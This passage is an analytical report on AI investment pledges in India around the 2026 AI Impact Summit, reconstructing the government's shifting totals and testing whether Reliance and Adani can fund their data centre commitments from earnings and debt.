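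The next largest deal with a stated value was a $600 million funding round for Neysa, an Indian start-up that rents out AI computing. Blackstone, an American private equity firm, led the round. Neysa will probably spend some of the money on GPUs, but it could also spend some on salaries and sales.

Several other companies announced projects without saying how much they would invest. Larsen & Toubro (L&T), an Indian engineering company, proposed a venture with Nvidia that the partners promoted as India's largest gigawatt-scale "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre built for AI. India's World lists two sites for the venture, 30 MW in Chennai and 40 MW in Mumbai, which total 70 MW, or 7% of a gigawatt.

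G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, said it would build a supercomputer in India with the American chipmaker Cerebras. TCS and another American chipmaker, AMD, agreed to design racks of AI servers that could support up to 200 MW of capacity. This deal covers equipment that could go into a data centre, so it does not necessarily add 200 MW to HyperVault's plans.

OpenAI's 100 MW deal has no stated price, but it has a named customer and a builder with an investor behind it, unlike most of Adani's $100 billion pledge. The official totals are in dollars, so they leave out deals without a price while counting the vaguest pledges in full.

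### Venture capital

The summit's investment figures also include $10 billion from Lightspeed and $5 billion over five years from General Catalyst, two American venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies. Together, these sums would make up most of the $20 billion that Vaishnaw attributed to venture capital and deep technology, a loose term for start-ups based on new science or engineering.

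General Catalyst's money appears to be for India, but not necessarily all for AI, since the firm also backs companies in other industries. Lightspeed's $10 billion may well include money for companies outside India, because the firm invests in many countries and the sum would be enormous for Indian start-ups alone. The pledge also has no clear end date.

Even if both sums were entirely for Indian AI companies, they would be a different kind of pledge from a data centre budget. A venture firm invests when it finds companies it likes at a price it accepts, and it can't know years ahead how many it will find. The start-ups would spend most of the money on staff and on renting computing power, perhaps some of it from Yotta or Reliance.

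Indian investor Anirudh Suri of the India Internet Fund told CNBC that not as much venture capital and private equity had yet come in for Indian AI entrepreneurs, according to Tech Wire Asia.

### The pledges side by side

The table includes Reliance and Adani for comparison. Its rows overlap, so the sums should not be added up.

| Company | Sum | Period | Date first announced | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
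| Reliance, with Jio | Rs 10 lakh crore (about $110 billion) | Seven years from 2026 | 19 February 2026 | AI data centres, according to the annual report |
| Adani Group | $100 billion | By 2035 | 17 February 2026 | AI data centres; unclear whether servers are included |
| Amazon | $35 billion | By 2030 | Before the summit | Its whole business in India |
| Microsoft, India | $17.5 billion | Four years | December 2025 | Cloud and AI infrastructure |
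| Microsoft, Global South | $50 billion, including the $17.5 billion | By 2030 | 18 February 2026 | AI in developing countries, India among them |
| Google | About $15 billion | 2026 to 2030 | 14 October 2025 | Visakhapatnam data centres, undersea cables and energy |
| Google, America-India Connect | No sum | Unclear | 18 February 2026 | Fibre-optic cables, possibly overlapping with the $15 billion |
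| Tata (HyperVault) | More than $6.5 billion; up to Rs 70,000 crore ($7.4 billion) in the later Hyderabad plan | Five to seven years | 9 October 2025 | About 1 GW of data centres, without chips |
| Tata and OpenAI | No sum | Multi-year | February 2026 | 100 MW from HyperVault, with an option to reach 1 GW |
| Lightspeed | $10 billion | Unclear | February 2026 | Stakes in start-ups; shares for India and AI unclear |
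| General Catalyst | $5 billion | Five years | February 2026 | Stakes in start-ups, not necessarily all in AI |
| Yotta | More than $2 billion | Unclear | 18 February 2026 | A computing hub with Nvidia chips |
| Blackstone and others, in Neysa | $600 million | One funding round | February 2026 | Growth of an AI computing start-up |
| L&T and Nvidia | No sum | Unclear | February 2026 | AI data centres, including 70 MW in Chennai and Mumbai |
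| G42 and Cerebras | No sum | Unclear | February 2026 | A supercomputer in India |

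## How the government arrived at its totals

Between January and March 2026, Indian ministers gave totals for AI investment that ranged from $70 billion to about $270 billion. The government has apparently never published an itemised list for any of them. A statement of 2 March comes closest, with sums for five companies. Most of the totals roughly equal the sum of the companies' headline figures, regardless of the period, country or kind of spending those figures cover.

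The figure of "more than $200 billion" is correct as a total of company pledges, since Reliance and Adani alone pledged $210 billion. But Vaishnaw, the IT minister, first said India could expect that much within two years, which the companies' own schedules don't support.

### From $70 billion to $250 billion

Vaishnaw gave the first of these totals in January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Chakravorty (2026), in *India to See Up To $150 Bn AI Infrastructure Investments in 2026*, reported that he said India had already secured commitments of $70 billion and would probably get another $50 billion to $80 billion over the next 12 months. On 30 January, he told a press conference that nearly $70 billion was already flowing into AI infrastructure and that the sum could double by the end of the summit, according to LexisNexis' *India AI Impact Summit has received phenomenal global response*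 (2026). Within the month, he had gone from describing the money as committed to describing it as already flowing, and had shortened his forecast for doubling it from a year to about three weeks.

The $200 billion figure dates from a press briefing on 17 February, the second day of the summit. In *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology* (2026), a set of edited excerpts from his summit remarks, Vaishnaw said that the "investment opportunity identified today" would probably exceed $200 billion over two years. The government's press office, PIB, was more definite, writing in *India’s AI Moment* (2026) that the money was "likely to flow" into India's AI ecosystem.

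News organisations reported the claim differently. Business Standard's *India eyeing $200 bn AI investments across stack layers in 2 yrs* (2026) described the $200 billion as investment commitments, which companies could make within two years and spend much later. ThePrint's *India to attract investments worth $200 billion in data centres* reported it as a hope, and only for data centres. Zee Business' *AI Mission 2.0 in pipeline, $200+ billion AI investment expected* gave the figure as up to $200 billion over two to three years. Outlook Business' *$200 Bn Investment Planned Across Five AI Layers* (2026) used both "up to" and "exceeding" $200 billion.

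Vaishnaw spoke of five layers of AI (applications, models, computing, infrastructure and energy), which cover much more than data centres. Including energy makes the total much easier to expand, because a solar farm could count as AI investment if a data centre might one day use its power.

On 20 February, Vaishnaw said pledges had "already crossed" $250 billion for infrastructure, plus about $20 billion of venture capital. He gave the figures informally, telling reporters he had just been asking two colleagues about the number and thought it was growing each day, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *$250 Billion Infra Commitments Secured at AI Summit* (2026) described the infrastructure as data centres, computing capacity, digital connectivity and power systems. Reuters' *Tech giants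 pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India* (2026) reported the minister's $250 billion figure but, in its own description of the summit, put the pledges at more than $200 billion.

In its official statement of 2 March, the government lowered the total back to "over $200 billion" and now described this investment only as expected. The Indian news agency PTI, however, reported that the same statement showed commitments of $240 billion. Later in March, a junior minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the commitments exceeded $250 billion.

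| Date in 2026 | Total | How ministers or the press described it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, Davos | $70 billion, rising to as much as $150 billion by the end of the year | Commitments already secured, with more likely | AI infrastructure |
| 30 January | Nearly $70 billion, which could double by the end of the summit | Already flowing | AI infrastructure |
| 17 February | Over $200 billion in two years | An opportunity, a hope, commitments or inflows, depending on the report | Five layers, including energy |
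| 20 February | Over $250 billion, plus about $20 billion | Pledges | Infrastructure, plus venture capital |
| 2 March, official statement | Over $200 billion | Expected | Infrastructure, models, hardware and applications |
| 2 March, PTI | $240 billion | Commitments | Companies in the official statement |
| March, Lok Sabha | Over $250 billion | Commitments announced | Infrastructure, models, hardware and applications |

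### Sums that fit

January's $70 billion total very probably included only pledges from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The three had pledged $67.5 billion between them, which a minister could fairly call nearly $70 billion. Chakravorty put Microsoft's commitment at over $20 billion through 2030, which would bring the sum to just over $70 billion.

If so, the total for "AI infrastructure" was too high from the start, because Amazon's pledge covered its whole Indian business. In July, Amazon added $13 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure. That raised its pledge to $48 billion, of which more than $21 billion was for AI and cloud, according to Prokerala's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026). If the $21 billion includes the new $13 billion, only about $8 billion of the original $35 billion was for AI and cloud. Counting only that $8 billion, January's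 total would have been a little over $40 billion.

Prokerala's own headline figure has the same problem. The article describes nearly $80 billion from the three companies as money for AI and cloud infrastructure, but that total includes all $48 billion from Amazon. The total falls to about $54 billion if only Amazon's AI and cloud spending is counted.

The $240 billion that PTI reported in March is the easiest total to reconstruct. Rediff's *AI Summit* (2026) and Daily Excelsior's *RIL, Adani, Google, Lightspeed among top investors that pledge USD 240 bn* (2026) list the sums in the government's statement: $110 billion from Reliance, $100 billion from Adani, $15 billion from Google, $10 billion from Lightspeed and $5 billion from General Catalyst. These add up to $240 billion. PTI also named Tata among the top investors, but the sum does not include its deal. Since the statement gave the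 total as "over $200 billion", a reporter may well have calculated the $240 billion figure.

Microsoft and Amazon are missing from that list. They had supplied more than three-quarters of January's probable total, and Roy had described their plans as part of the $200 billion pipeline as recently as 17 February. As the official figure rose from $70 billion to $240 billion, it gained the Reliance and Adani pledges but apparently lost the two largest earlier ones. Including those two would raise the total to $292.5 billion.

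The $250 billion total of 20 February is harder to reconstruct. The pledges from Reliance, Adani and the three American companies add up to $277.5 billion, which a minister would probably have described as more than $270 billion. Replacing Amazon's pledge with Tata's original $6.5 billion data centre plan and Yotta's $2 billion gives $251 billion. The total could also be Adani's $250 billion "ecosystem" figure, though that would mean excluding Reliance's pledge. With so many pledges to choose from, it is easy to find a combination close to $250 billion, so none of these sums is good evidence of what officials counted.

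Entrepreneur India's *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments* put the venture capital figure at about $17 billion, and Vaishnaw said about $20 billion on 20 February. Lightspeed and General Catalyst account for $15 billion of Vaishnaw's figure. The remaining $5 billion is also hard to trace to any large announcement. Entrepreneur India's example of another investor is Peak XV, which put Rs 160 crore, or about $18 million, into five start-ups, about 0.4% of the remainder.

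### Could $200 billion arrive in two years?

Most of the companies gave a period for their pledges, so spreading each pledge evenly over its period gives a rough estimate of spending in the first two years. The table generously counts pledges without an end date in full.

| Pledge | Period | Two-year share, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance, $110 billion | Seven years | 31 |
| Adani, $100 billion | Ten years, 2026 to 2035 | 20 |
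| Amazon, $35 billion | Five years, to 2030 | 14 |
| Microsoft, $17.5 billion | Four years | 9 |
| Google, $15 billion | Five years | 6 |
| Tata, $6.5 billion | Five to seven years | 2 |
| General Catalyst, $5 billion | Five years | 2 |
| Lightspeed, $10 billion | None given | 10 |
| Yotta, $2 billion | None given | 2 |
| Neysa funding round, $0.6 billion | None given | 0.6 |
| Total | | About 97 |

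That is less than half of $200 billion, even including all of Amazon's warehouses and Lightspeed's money. Reliance and Adani, which make up most of the official totals, would together contribute about $51 billion. Mandayam's heading mistakenly gives the Adani pledge a 2030 deadline. Using that date would double Adani's share to $40 billion and raise the total to about $117 billion.

Actual spending in the first two years will probably be lower still, because companies need land, permits and grid connections before they can spend much on buildings, and they generally buy the chips last. The two-year claim would hold only if companies spent most of the money at the beginning. At an even pace, all these pledges together would not pass $200 billion until 2030.

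Vaishnaw might have meant that companies would commit $200 billion within two years, as Business Standard understood him. Commitments reached that total within two days, once both Adani and Reliance had made their pledges. But PIB wrote about money flowing into India, and the state broadcaster's *India Expects Over $200 Billion AI Investment in Next Two Years* (News On AIR, 2026) also presented the figure as investment. Most readers would have understood that companies would spend $200 billion by early 2028.

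### How the totals grow

The totals give an inflated impression mainly because they combine pledges that cover different time spans. A dollar that Microsoft plans to spend by 2029 counts the same as a dollar that Adani plans to spend in 2035, so the sum looks like an amount India will get soon. Dividing each pledge by its number of years would give a much smaller figure, roughly $40 billion a year at first, even with all of Amazon's spending included.

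Governments and journalists can also include the same pledge in several successive totals. Google's $15 billion was probably part of the $70 billion in January, and it was part of the $200 billion pipeline in February. In March, the government listed it among the investments that the summit had "catalysed". Each total may have counted Google only once, but it would be a mistake to treat the $240 billion in March as new money on top of the $70 billion in January.

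Two pledges can also cover the same building, as Google's and Adani's may at Visakhapatnam. Even if Adani's joint venture built the whole gigawatt there and both companies counted all of it, the overlap would be about $8 billion, or 3% of $250 billion. Venture capital overlaps with data centre investment when a start-up uses it to rent chips that a data centre company has already counted, but this overlap is too small to change the totals much.

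The press produced the largest totals by including money that nobody had pledged. The total in *Microsoft, TCS, Reliance, Adani, Yotta and others commit over $360 billion* (Ganguly, 2026) almost certainly includes the $150 billion that Adani expected other firms to invest, since Reliance's $109.8 billion, Yotta's $2 billion and Adani's full $250 billion "ecosystem" add up to $361.8 billion. It seems to leave out Microsoft's $50 billion for the Global South, even though the headline lists Microsoft first.

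The government was more careful on this point. If it had counted both Reliance's pledge and Adani's extra $150 billion, its total would have been at least $360 billion, far above any figure a minister claimed.

### The reply to Parliament

The March reply to the Lok Sabha should give the most reliable official figure, because a ministry prepares a written answer in advance, while Vaishnaw gave his $250 billion figure in passing at a press conference. Answering questions from three members of Parliament, Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, said the summit had cost Rs 65 crore (about $7 million) up to 9 March and that companies and others had announced commitments exceeding $250 billion, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

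The reply used the same four categories as the 2 March statement (infrastructure, foundation models, hardware and applications), but its total was $50 billion higher. Prasada's staff may have reused Vaishnaw's figure from 20 February, while whoever wrote the statement used the one from 17 February.

Prasada also said that large Indian companies had together announced plans to invest over $100 billion in AI infrastructure and digital ecosystems. This is true but badly understates the total, since Reliance and Adani alone had announced $210 billion, as Outlook Business' *Ambani, Adani Pledge $210 Bn For India's AI Push* reported during the summit. The sentence might have been written before Ambani's speech, when Adani's $100 billion was the only Indian pledge of that size.

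The known foreign pledges for India, from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Lightspeed and General Catalyst, add up to $82.5 billion, including money for Amazon's online shop and whatever Lightspeed spends in other countries. That is much less than the amount of up to $150 billion that a member of Parliament would conclude was coming from abroad after subtracting one of the government's totals from the other.

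### The government's case

At the press conference on 20 February, Vaishnaw said the world's confidence in India mattered more than the exact total (LatestLY, 2026). His view has some merit. A government that wants private companies to pay for its computing has to persuade them that others will invest too, because suppliers, lenders and power companies all plan around expected demand. Vaishnaw had also told Roy that a trusted AI ecosystem would attract investment. The budget's tax holiday gave foreign cloud companies a reason to invest regardless of what officials said.

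Reliance and Adani, two Indian groups that already have most of their business in India, account for 87.5% of the $240 billion, so the total is a poor measure of foreign confidence in the country. The American companies' $67.5 billion is better evidence of that confidence, but they had announced it before the summit began.

At the same press conference, a journalist asked Vaishnaw how he would make sure that the summit's voluntary commitments, namely AI companies' safety commitments and the New Delhi Declaration, were carried out. He answered that there had been "real MOUs, real understanding". He was not directly defending the investment figures, for which MoUs would have been weak support.

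His stronger argument was the IndiaAI Mission, the government's own programme, which had obtained 38,000 GPUs against a target of 10,000 and supported 12 AI models instead of the planned two. That record is a reason to take the ministry's targets for its own spending seriously, but the ministry does not have the same control over what Reliance or Adani does.

In his written reply, Prasada said the summit was not designed to estimate economic growth or jobs, and that the IndiaAI Mission would take forward the discussions held there.

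### Official follow-up since July

Ministers have continued to give Parliament detailed figures on the government's own programme. In July, Vaishnaw reported that the IndiaAI Mission had supported 237 projects with 9.3 million hours of GPU time, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The ministry does not appear to have published similar details for the private pledges, such as a list of projects or the amount companies have spent.

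The most useful official figure since the summit is for installed data centre capacity. On 5 August, Prasada told the Lok Sabha that India's capacity had grown from 375 MW in 2020 to about 1,575 MW, close to the 1.5 GW that TCS had estimated the previous October, as News Arena India's *India’s data centre capacity up four times as AI demand surges* (2026) reported. A reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, gave the same figure and added an official estimate that data centres would need about 17 GW of power by 2031-32, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Government promotes sustainable growth of data centres through energy-efficient and clean energy* (2026). If ministers keep reporting installed capacity, the public can check whether India is building on the scale of the pledges, but not which company paid for the data centres or how much of the capacity is for AI.

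A semiconductor figure Vaishnaw gave in September suggests that his ministry counts planned investments as commitments before the companies' boards have approved them. He said India had received $12 billion of investment commitments under the second phase of its semiconductor programme. Sahoo (2026), in *India Received Investment Commitments Of $12 billion Under Semicon 2.0*, reported that Vaishnaw did not name the companies, which were to make their announcements after getting approval from their boards and shareholders.

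## Whether the companies can pay: evidence from their accounts

Reliance can't pay for its pledge out of its present earnings while also investing in its other businesses at the current rate. It could probably pay if its earnings double within five years, as Ambani says they will, or if lenders and partners provide most of the money. Adani's pledge already depends on lenders, because its data centre venture plans to borrow most of the cost of each building.

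### Reliance's yearly bill

Reliance's pledge of Rs 10 lakh crore over seven years averages about Rs 1.43 lakh crore a year. That is almost as much as the Rs 1.44 lakh crore of capex it spent in FY26 on all its businesses, including refining, telecoms, retail and solar power. FY26 capex was also above the recent average. Over the last five years, capex totalled Rs 6,48,428 crore, or about Rs 1.30 lakh crore a year, according to the text of the June shareholder address in FinTech BizNews' *Reliance Intelligence Building AI Services In 22 Indian Languages* (2026).

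If the whole pledge is extra spending, Reliance will have to roughly double its capex, to Rs 2.87 lakh crore a year. It could avoid this by cutting investment elsewhere, or by counting projects it had already planned, such as the Kutch solar farm and the power line from there to Jamnagar.

Reliance has some room to cut spending, because Jio has finished the most expensive part of its 5G network. Reliance's chief financial officer, V Srikanth, told analysts on 17 July that the larger capex at Jio had "scaled down", according to the transcript in Reliance Industries' *RIL Q1 FY2026* (2026). He also said that Jio had capitalised more than Rs 1 lakh crore of assets in the year to March 2026, meaning that it stopped treating them as under construction and began charging their depreciation and interest against profit. This accounting step freed no cash, but it suggests that a very large building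 programme is mostly over.

Reliance also has other projects to fund. In June, it told shareholders that it would invest Rs 30,000 crore in food factories over three years. That is Rs 10,000 crore a year, or 7% of what the AI pledge would need a year. It also said it would triple the planned capacity of its battery factory. It is expanding its solar factories and building a large PVC plant, and Jio is considering its own satellite network. When an analyst asked on the July call what the satellites would cost, Jio's head of strategy, Anshuman Thakur, declined to say.

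In Reliance's favour, it is used to spending on this scale. Ambani told shareholders that the company had made almost a third of all capital investment by India's 50 largest companies over the past five years.

### What seven years of earnings would cover

The usual starting point for judging what a company can afford is EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. It roughly measures the cash a business produces before it pays lenders and taxes or buys new equipment. Reliance's EBITDA in FY26 was Rs 2,07,911 crore ($21.9 billion), which included a one-off gain of Rs 8,924 crore from selling investments, according to its April results (Reliance Industries, 2026).

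A doubled capex budget of Rs 2.87 lakh crore would exceed that EBITDA by about Rs 79,000 crore a year, before any interest, tax or dividends. But earnings may grow. Ambani told shareholders in June he was "absolutely confident" that Reliance could more than double its EBITDA over the next five years.

The table tests the pledge over the seven financial years FY27 to FY33. The first column assumes that earnings stay at the FY26 level. The second also assumes that Reliance halves its other investment. In the third, EBITDA doubles by FY31, as Ambani expects, and then stays level. Tax takes the same share of EBITDA as in FY26. The borrowing row shows how much Reliance could add to its net debt while staying within its own limit of one year's EBITDA.

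| Rs lakh crore over seven years | Earnings flat | Earnings flat, other capex halved | Earnings double by FY31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 14.6 | 14.6 | 24.4 |
| Tax | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| AI pledge | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Other capex | 10.1 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Surplus or shortfall | −7.5 | −2.4 | +1.1 |
| Extra borrowing within the limit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Left for interest and dividends | −6.6 | −1.6 | +4.0 |

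The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. The estimate is crude because it leaves out whatever Jio pays for radio spectrum, which Reliance excludes from its capex figures, and the first two columns leave out any income from the new data centres. Even so, the first shortfall is about two-thirds of the pledge, so small corrections wouldn't remove it. If earnings stayed flat, Reliance would fall short even after halving its investment in everything else.

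If earnings double, Reliance can afford the pledge and have about Rs 57,000 crore a year left for interest and dividends. The argument that it can pay therefore depends mainly on Ambani's growth forecast.

Reliance has doubled its EBITDA before, from Rs 97,580 crore in FY21 to the FY26 figure, and would have done so even without the one-off gain. But FY21 was the first year of the Covid pandemic, so the starting point was low, and adding another Rs 2 lakh crore is harder than adding Rs 1 lakh crore. To double again in five years, EBITDA would have to grow about 15% a year.

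Reliance can't freely use all this cash either. Jio Platforms produced Rs 76,255 crore of the FY26 EBITDA, more than a third, and outside investors own about a third of Jio. If Jio pays a dividend to help its parent build data centres, those investors must receive their share too. Without Jio, the rest of the group produced about Rs 1.32 lakh crore of EBITDA, which is less than one year's spending if the pledge is spread evenly. Reliance's ability to pay therefore depends a good deal on Jio contributing, as Ambani's phrase "Jio, together with Reliance" suggests it will.

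### How much Reliance can borrow

At the end of March 2026, Reliance had debts of Rs 3,74,421 crore and cash of Rs 2,49,704 crore. Its net debt was therefore Rs 1,24,717 crore, or 0.6 times its annual EBITDA, which is low for a company with so many factories and networks. If Reliance spent the pledged money evenly, its cash would cover 21 months of the pledge, but spending all that cash would triple its net debt.

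S&P rates Reliance A- and Moody's rates it Baa1, each two notches above the Indian government's rating. In July, Srikanth described the Moody's rating as an upgrade. These ratings suggest that the agencies either think Reliance can afford its plans or don't expect it to borrow all the money for them.

Reliance also limits its own borrowing. In its July presentation to analysts, Reliance Industries (2026) said its policy was to keep net debt below one times EBITDA "across business cycles". Net debt was then Rs 1,22,914 crore and EBITDA over the previous 12 months was Rs 2,03,954 crore, so the company could borrow about Rs 81,000 crore more before reaching the limit, which would pay for less than seven months of the pledged spending.

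Data centres are hard to finance within this limit. To borrow Rs 100 for a data centre and stay at one times EBITDA, Reliance would need the building to earn about Rs 100 a year, but landlords do not earn back the full cost of a building every year. AdaniConneX, for example, expects to take about seven years to repay loans covering most of its construction costs at Visakhapatnam. If Reliance financed its data centres in the same way and kept the debt in its own accounts, it would soon have to break or change its limit.

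Reliance could avoid this by putting the data centres into a joint venture that it did not control outright, because the venture's loans would normally stay out of Reliance's reported debt. If the venture borrowed 75% of the Rs 10 lakh crore, its owners would need to provide Rs 2.5 lakh crore, or about Rs 36,000 crore a year. That is a quarter of Reliance's FY26 capex, and the company could probably afford it without a dramatic rise in earnings. But banks would have to lend the remaining Rs 7.5 lakh crore, and they would want to see customers first.

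Srikanth left this possibility open on the July call. When Puneet Gulati, an analyst at HSBC, asked about capex for the full year and where it was going, Srikanth would not give a figure. He said Reliance looked at all its capex "through this prism of rankings and ratings", which gave it the flexibility to phase its projects and perhaps bring in partners. So if the AI plan ever threatened the company's credit ratings, Reliance would probably slow it down.

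For now, Reliance is paying for its first large customer project itself, a 168 MW data centre for Meta at Jamnagar. When Gulati asked whether it would use partners' money, Thakur said that Reliance was building the centre "on our own balance sheet" and that the group had enough capacity "at this point in time", but that it was too early to say how the financing would develop. This is good evidence that Reliance can fund a first building, but much weaker evidence for several gigawatts.

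### Spending since the pledge

Reliance's capex has not jumped since February. In the first quarter of FY27, April to June 2026, it was Rs 38,682 crore. Spending the pledge evenly would take about Rs 35,700 crore a quarter, which would have left about Rs 3,000 crore for all its other businesses.

| Quarter | Capex, Rs crore |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 29,875 |
| July to September 2025 | 40,010 |
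| October to December 2025 | 33,826 |
| January to March 2026 | 40,560 |
| April to June 2026 | 38,682 |

The figures for the first two quarters are from the October 2025 results of Reliance Industries (2025). Spending in April to June 2026 was Rs 8,807 crore higher than a year earlier. If the entire increase went to AI, it would still be only a quarter of the even pace. AI spending could in theory exceed the increase, since Jio was spending less on its network, which may have freed money for AI.

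Reliance doesn't publish a figure for AI capex. Its July presentation listed three uses of the quarter's money: new energy, the retail network for fast local delivery, and oil and chemicals. But Srikanth told analysts that the company's finances were also supporting "the data center", so it was evidently spending something on AI. The amount may have been too small to list, or some of it may have been in another category. The solar farm meant to power Jamnagar, for instance, would naturally count as new energy.

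Reliance could start slowly and still meet its pledge, but it would have to spend more in later years. If it spent Rs 35,000 crore on AI in the first year, it would have to spend an average of Rs 1.61 lakh crore a year over the other six, more than its entire capex in FY26.

Earnings have been much stronger since then, mainly because of the war in West Asia. EconoTimes' *Reliance Reports Record Quarterly Profit as Oil and Jio Lift Results* (2026) reports that EBITDA rose 23.9% from a year earlier to Rs 62,409 crore in the second quarter of FY27. Net profit for Reliance's own shareholders was Rs 25,548 crore, above the Rs 21,368 crore expected by analysts in a Bloomberg poll, according to Business Standard's *Powered by fuel earnings, Reliance Industries tops Sep quarter estimates* (2026).

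EBITDA for the half-year was about Rs 1.16 lakh crore, including Rs 54,000 crore in the first quarter. If the second half matches the first, the full-year figure will be 12% higher than in FY26, or 17% higher without the one-off gain, which is close to the pace Ambani needs.

It is less clear that the growth will last. Oil and chemicals supplied a little over 80% of the second-quarter increase in revenue and operating profit, and prices of transport fuels were 50% to 78% higher than a year before. In *RIL posts record Q2 revenue on strong Jio, O2C show*, Khan (2026) attributed the 44.2% rise in the division's revenue to high energy prices. Earlier in the year, the same war had hurt refining margins by raising the cost of crude, freight and insurance. Refining profits can fall quickly, so a few good quarters are weak evidence that the company can pay for seven years of construction.

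The retail business has done worse. Its profit fell 24.3% in the quarter, to Rs 2,611 crore, partly because Reliance has been spending heavily on quick deliveries. Business Standard's *Recovery in retail growth, margins key triggers for Reliance Industries* (2026) reported in November that oil and chemicals had driven recent upgrades to earnings forecasts, but a retail recovery was still crucial for the share price. Dinesh Taluja, the retail division's chief financial officer, told analysts in July that he aimed to double its EBITDA in three years, though he called that "a stretch".

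### What Ambani told shareholders in June

Ambani did not repeat the Rs 10 lakh crore figure at the annual shareholder meeting on 19 June 2026, four months after announcing it. The speeches that day discussed AI at length and included many other figures, such as the food factory budget, a $3 billion contract to supply green ammonia to Samsung C&T, and a target of enabling $125 billion to $150 billion of exports by 2032.

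The company had used the figure in its annual report and called it a commitment in late May, so the omission doesn't amount to a withdrawal. But Ambani did not explain how the company will pay for the largest investment in its history, and a shareholder meeting is the obvious occasion to do so.

He also gave a shorter timetable, saying that the infrastructure for Reliance Intelligence was being built "at breakneck speed" and would "fully operationalise over the next couple of years". If he meant the entire Rs 10 lakh crore programme, Reliance would need to spend about Rs 5 lakh crore a year, more than twice its EBITDA. He more likely meant the first stage at Jamnagar, in which case shareholders heard about a much smaller project than the one he described at the summit.

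### The Jio share sale

Jio Platforms' listing in October 2026 did very little to pay for the pledge directly. Jio sold new shares for Rs 30,213 crore, according to IANS's *Jio Platforms shares trade nearly flat after strong listing* (2026). This was the largest initial public offering in Indian history, but the money raised equalled only 3% of the pledge.

In June, Jio planned to use up to Rs 27,500 crore of its IPO proceeds to repay its telecom subsidiary's foreign-currency loans, according to ANI's *Jio Files DRHP with SEBI for IPO, Aims to Reduce Debt* (2026). At the time, it hoped to raise about Rs 37,700 crore, The Week's *Jio Platforms IPO values firm above $130 billion* (2026) reported, so about Rs 10,000 crore would have remained after the repayment. The IPO raised less than Jio had hoped. If the company kept to the same repayment plan, about Rs 2,700 crore remained, or 0.3% of the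 pledge, before the costs of the sale.

A prospectus is better evidence than a speech because a company and its directors can be legally liable for misleading statements in it. If Jio had firm plans to spend several lakh crore on data centres, investors buying its shares would have needed to know. The pledge was not in the abridged draft. That fits with what Thakur told analysts in July, when he said the Meta data centre was "not from Jio" but from Reliance and its AI business.

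Daily Pioneer's *Jio Platforms IPO* (2026), however, presented AI as one of several things that could drive Jio's next phase of growth. Jio can sell AI services without owning the data centres, and probably will. But people who bought Jio shares to own part of the Jamnagar project may not have got a stake in it.

The listing could still help Reliance indirectly, because repaying loans reduces the group's debt and gives it more room to borrow for other things. The listing also gave Reliance's stake a market price. Jio's shares closed nearly 27% up on the first day, which valued the company at more than Rs 13 lakh crore (MK, 2026, *Jio Platforms ends debut 27% up, m-cap tops Rs 13 lakh crore*). Reliance owned 66.43% before the sale and should own a little under 65% now, worth about Rs 8.4 lakh crore.

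On paper, Reliance holds Jio shares worth more than four-fifths of the pledge. Selling a tenth of Jio at that price would raise Rs 1.3 lakh crore, enough to fund about 11 months of the pledge if the spending is spread evenly, and Reliance would keep its majority. But a sale that large would probably push the price down, and Reliance has not said it plans one. Investors bid for 22 times as many shares as Jio offered in October, but that offer was less than a quarter the size of a one-tenth sale, and bidders often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction of their order.

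Indian companies are also competing with AI companies for investors. The day after Jio's debut, The New Indian Express' *Stellar Jio debut can't mask India's AI gaps* (2026) observed that global investors were already turning their attention to the much bigger share sale planned by Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models.

### Adani's reliance on lenders

Adani has pledged $100 billion by 2035, or about $10 billion a year. The group has also promised another $55 billion, with no deadline, for renewable energy. If it spends that by 2035 too, the two pledges will total $15.5 billion a year, slightly more than Reliance invested in all its businesses in FY26.

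Comparing this with Adani's earnings is harder because the pledge does not specify which of the group's listed companies will pay. The ports company's profits belong to its shareholders, and a data centre company elsewhere in the group has no automatic claim on them. Adding up the group's earnings would therefore overstate the money available for data centres.

Google's campus at Visakhapatnam gives a better idea of how Adani might pay. AdaniConneX expects to borrow 70% to 80% of the construction cost there. If it financed the full $100 billion the same way, lenders would provide $70 billion to $80 billion and the owners $20 billion to $30 billion. Adani Enterprises owns half of AdaniConneX, so its share would be $10 billion to $15 billion, or at most $1.5 billion a year.

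That makes the pledge look much easier to afford, but only if "direct investment" by the group includes money from banks and EdgeConneX. EdgeConneX would also have to match Adani's contributions for a decade, and Adani's announcement included no promise from EdgeConneX to do so. If Adani meant $100 billion of its own money, it would need to find seven to ten times as much.

AdaniConneX would repay earlier loans while taking out new ones. Suppose it borrowed $7.5 billion every year and repaid each loan in seven equal annual instalments. Its total debt would level off at about $30 billion after seven years, when repayments would match new borrowing. Rent from finished buildings would then have to cover $7.5 billion a year in repayments, plus interest. Each building could therefore be a sound investment for a bank even though the whole programme depended on AdaniConneX finding new tenants every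 year.

Servers could change this calculation, because a GPU may be out of date before a seven-year loan ends. At Visakhapatnam the customer supplies the GPUs, so Adani and its lenders do not bear this risk. If a large part of the $100 billion is for chips, banks would probably lend a smaller share of the cost or want their money back sooner, and Adani would have to contribute more itself.

The accounts of Adani Enterprises will show only part of this. Under Indian accounting rules, a company normally reports its interest in a joint venture as a single item and leaves the venture's loans out of its own debt, so AdaniConneX could borrow billions of dollars without much change in Adani Enterprises' reported debt. Investors who want to follow the pledge will also need the venture's own accounts, which won't cover any campus that Adani builds through another company.

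## How much data centre capacity the money would buy

Reliance's Rs 10 lakh crore would buy roughly 3 GW of data centres full of AI chips, or about four times as much if its customers supplied their own chips. Either amount is more than India's operating capacity today. Adani's $100 billion is more than 5 GW of buildings alone would cost, so it probably includes some chips.

### What a megawatt costs in India

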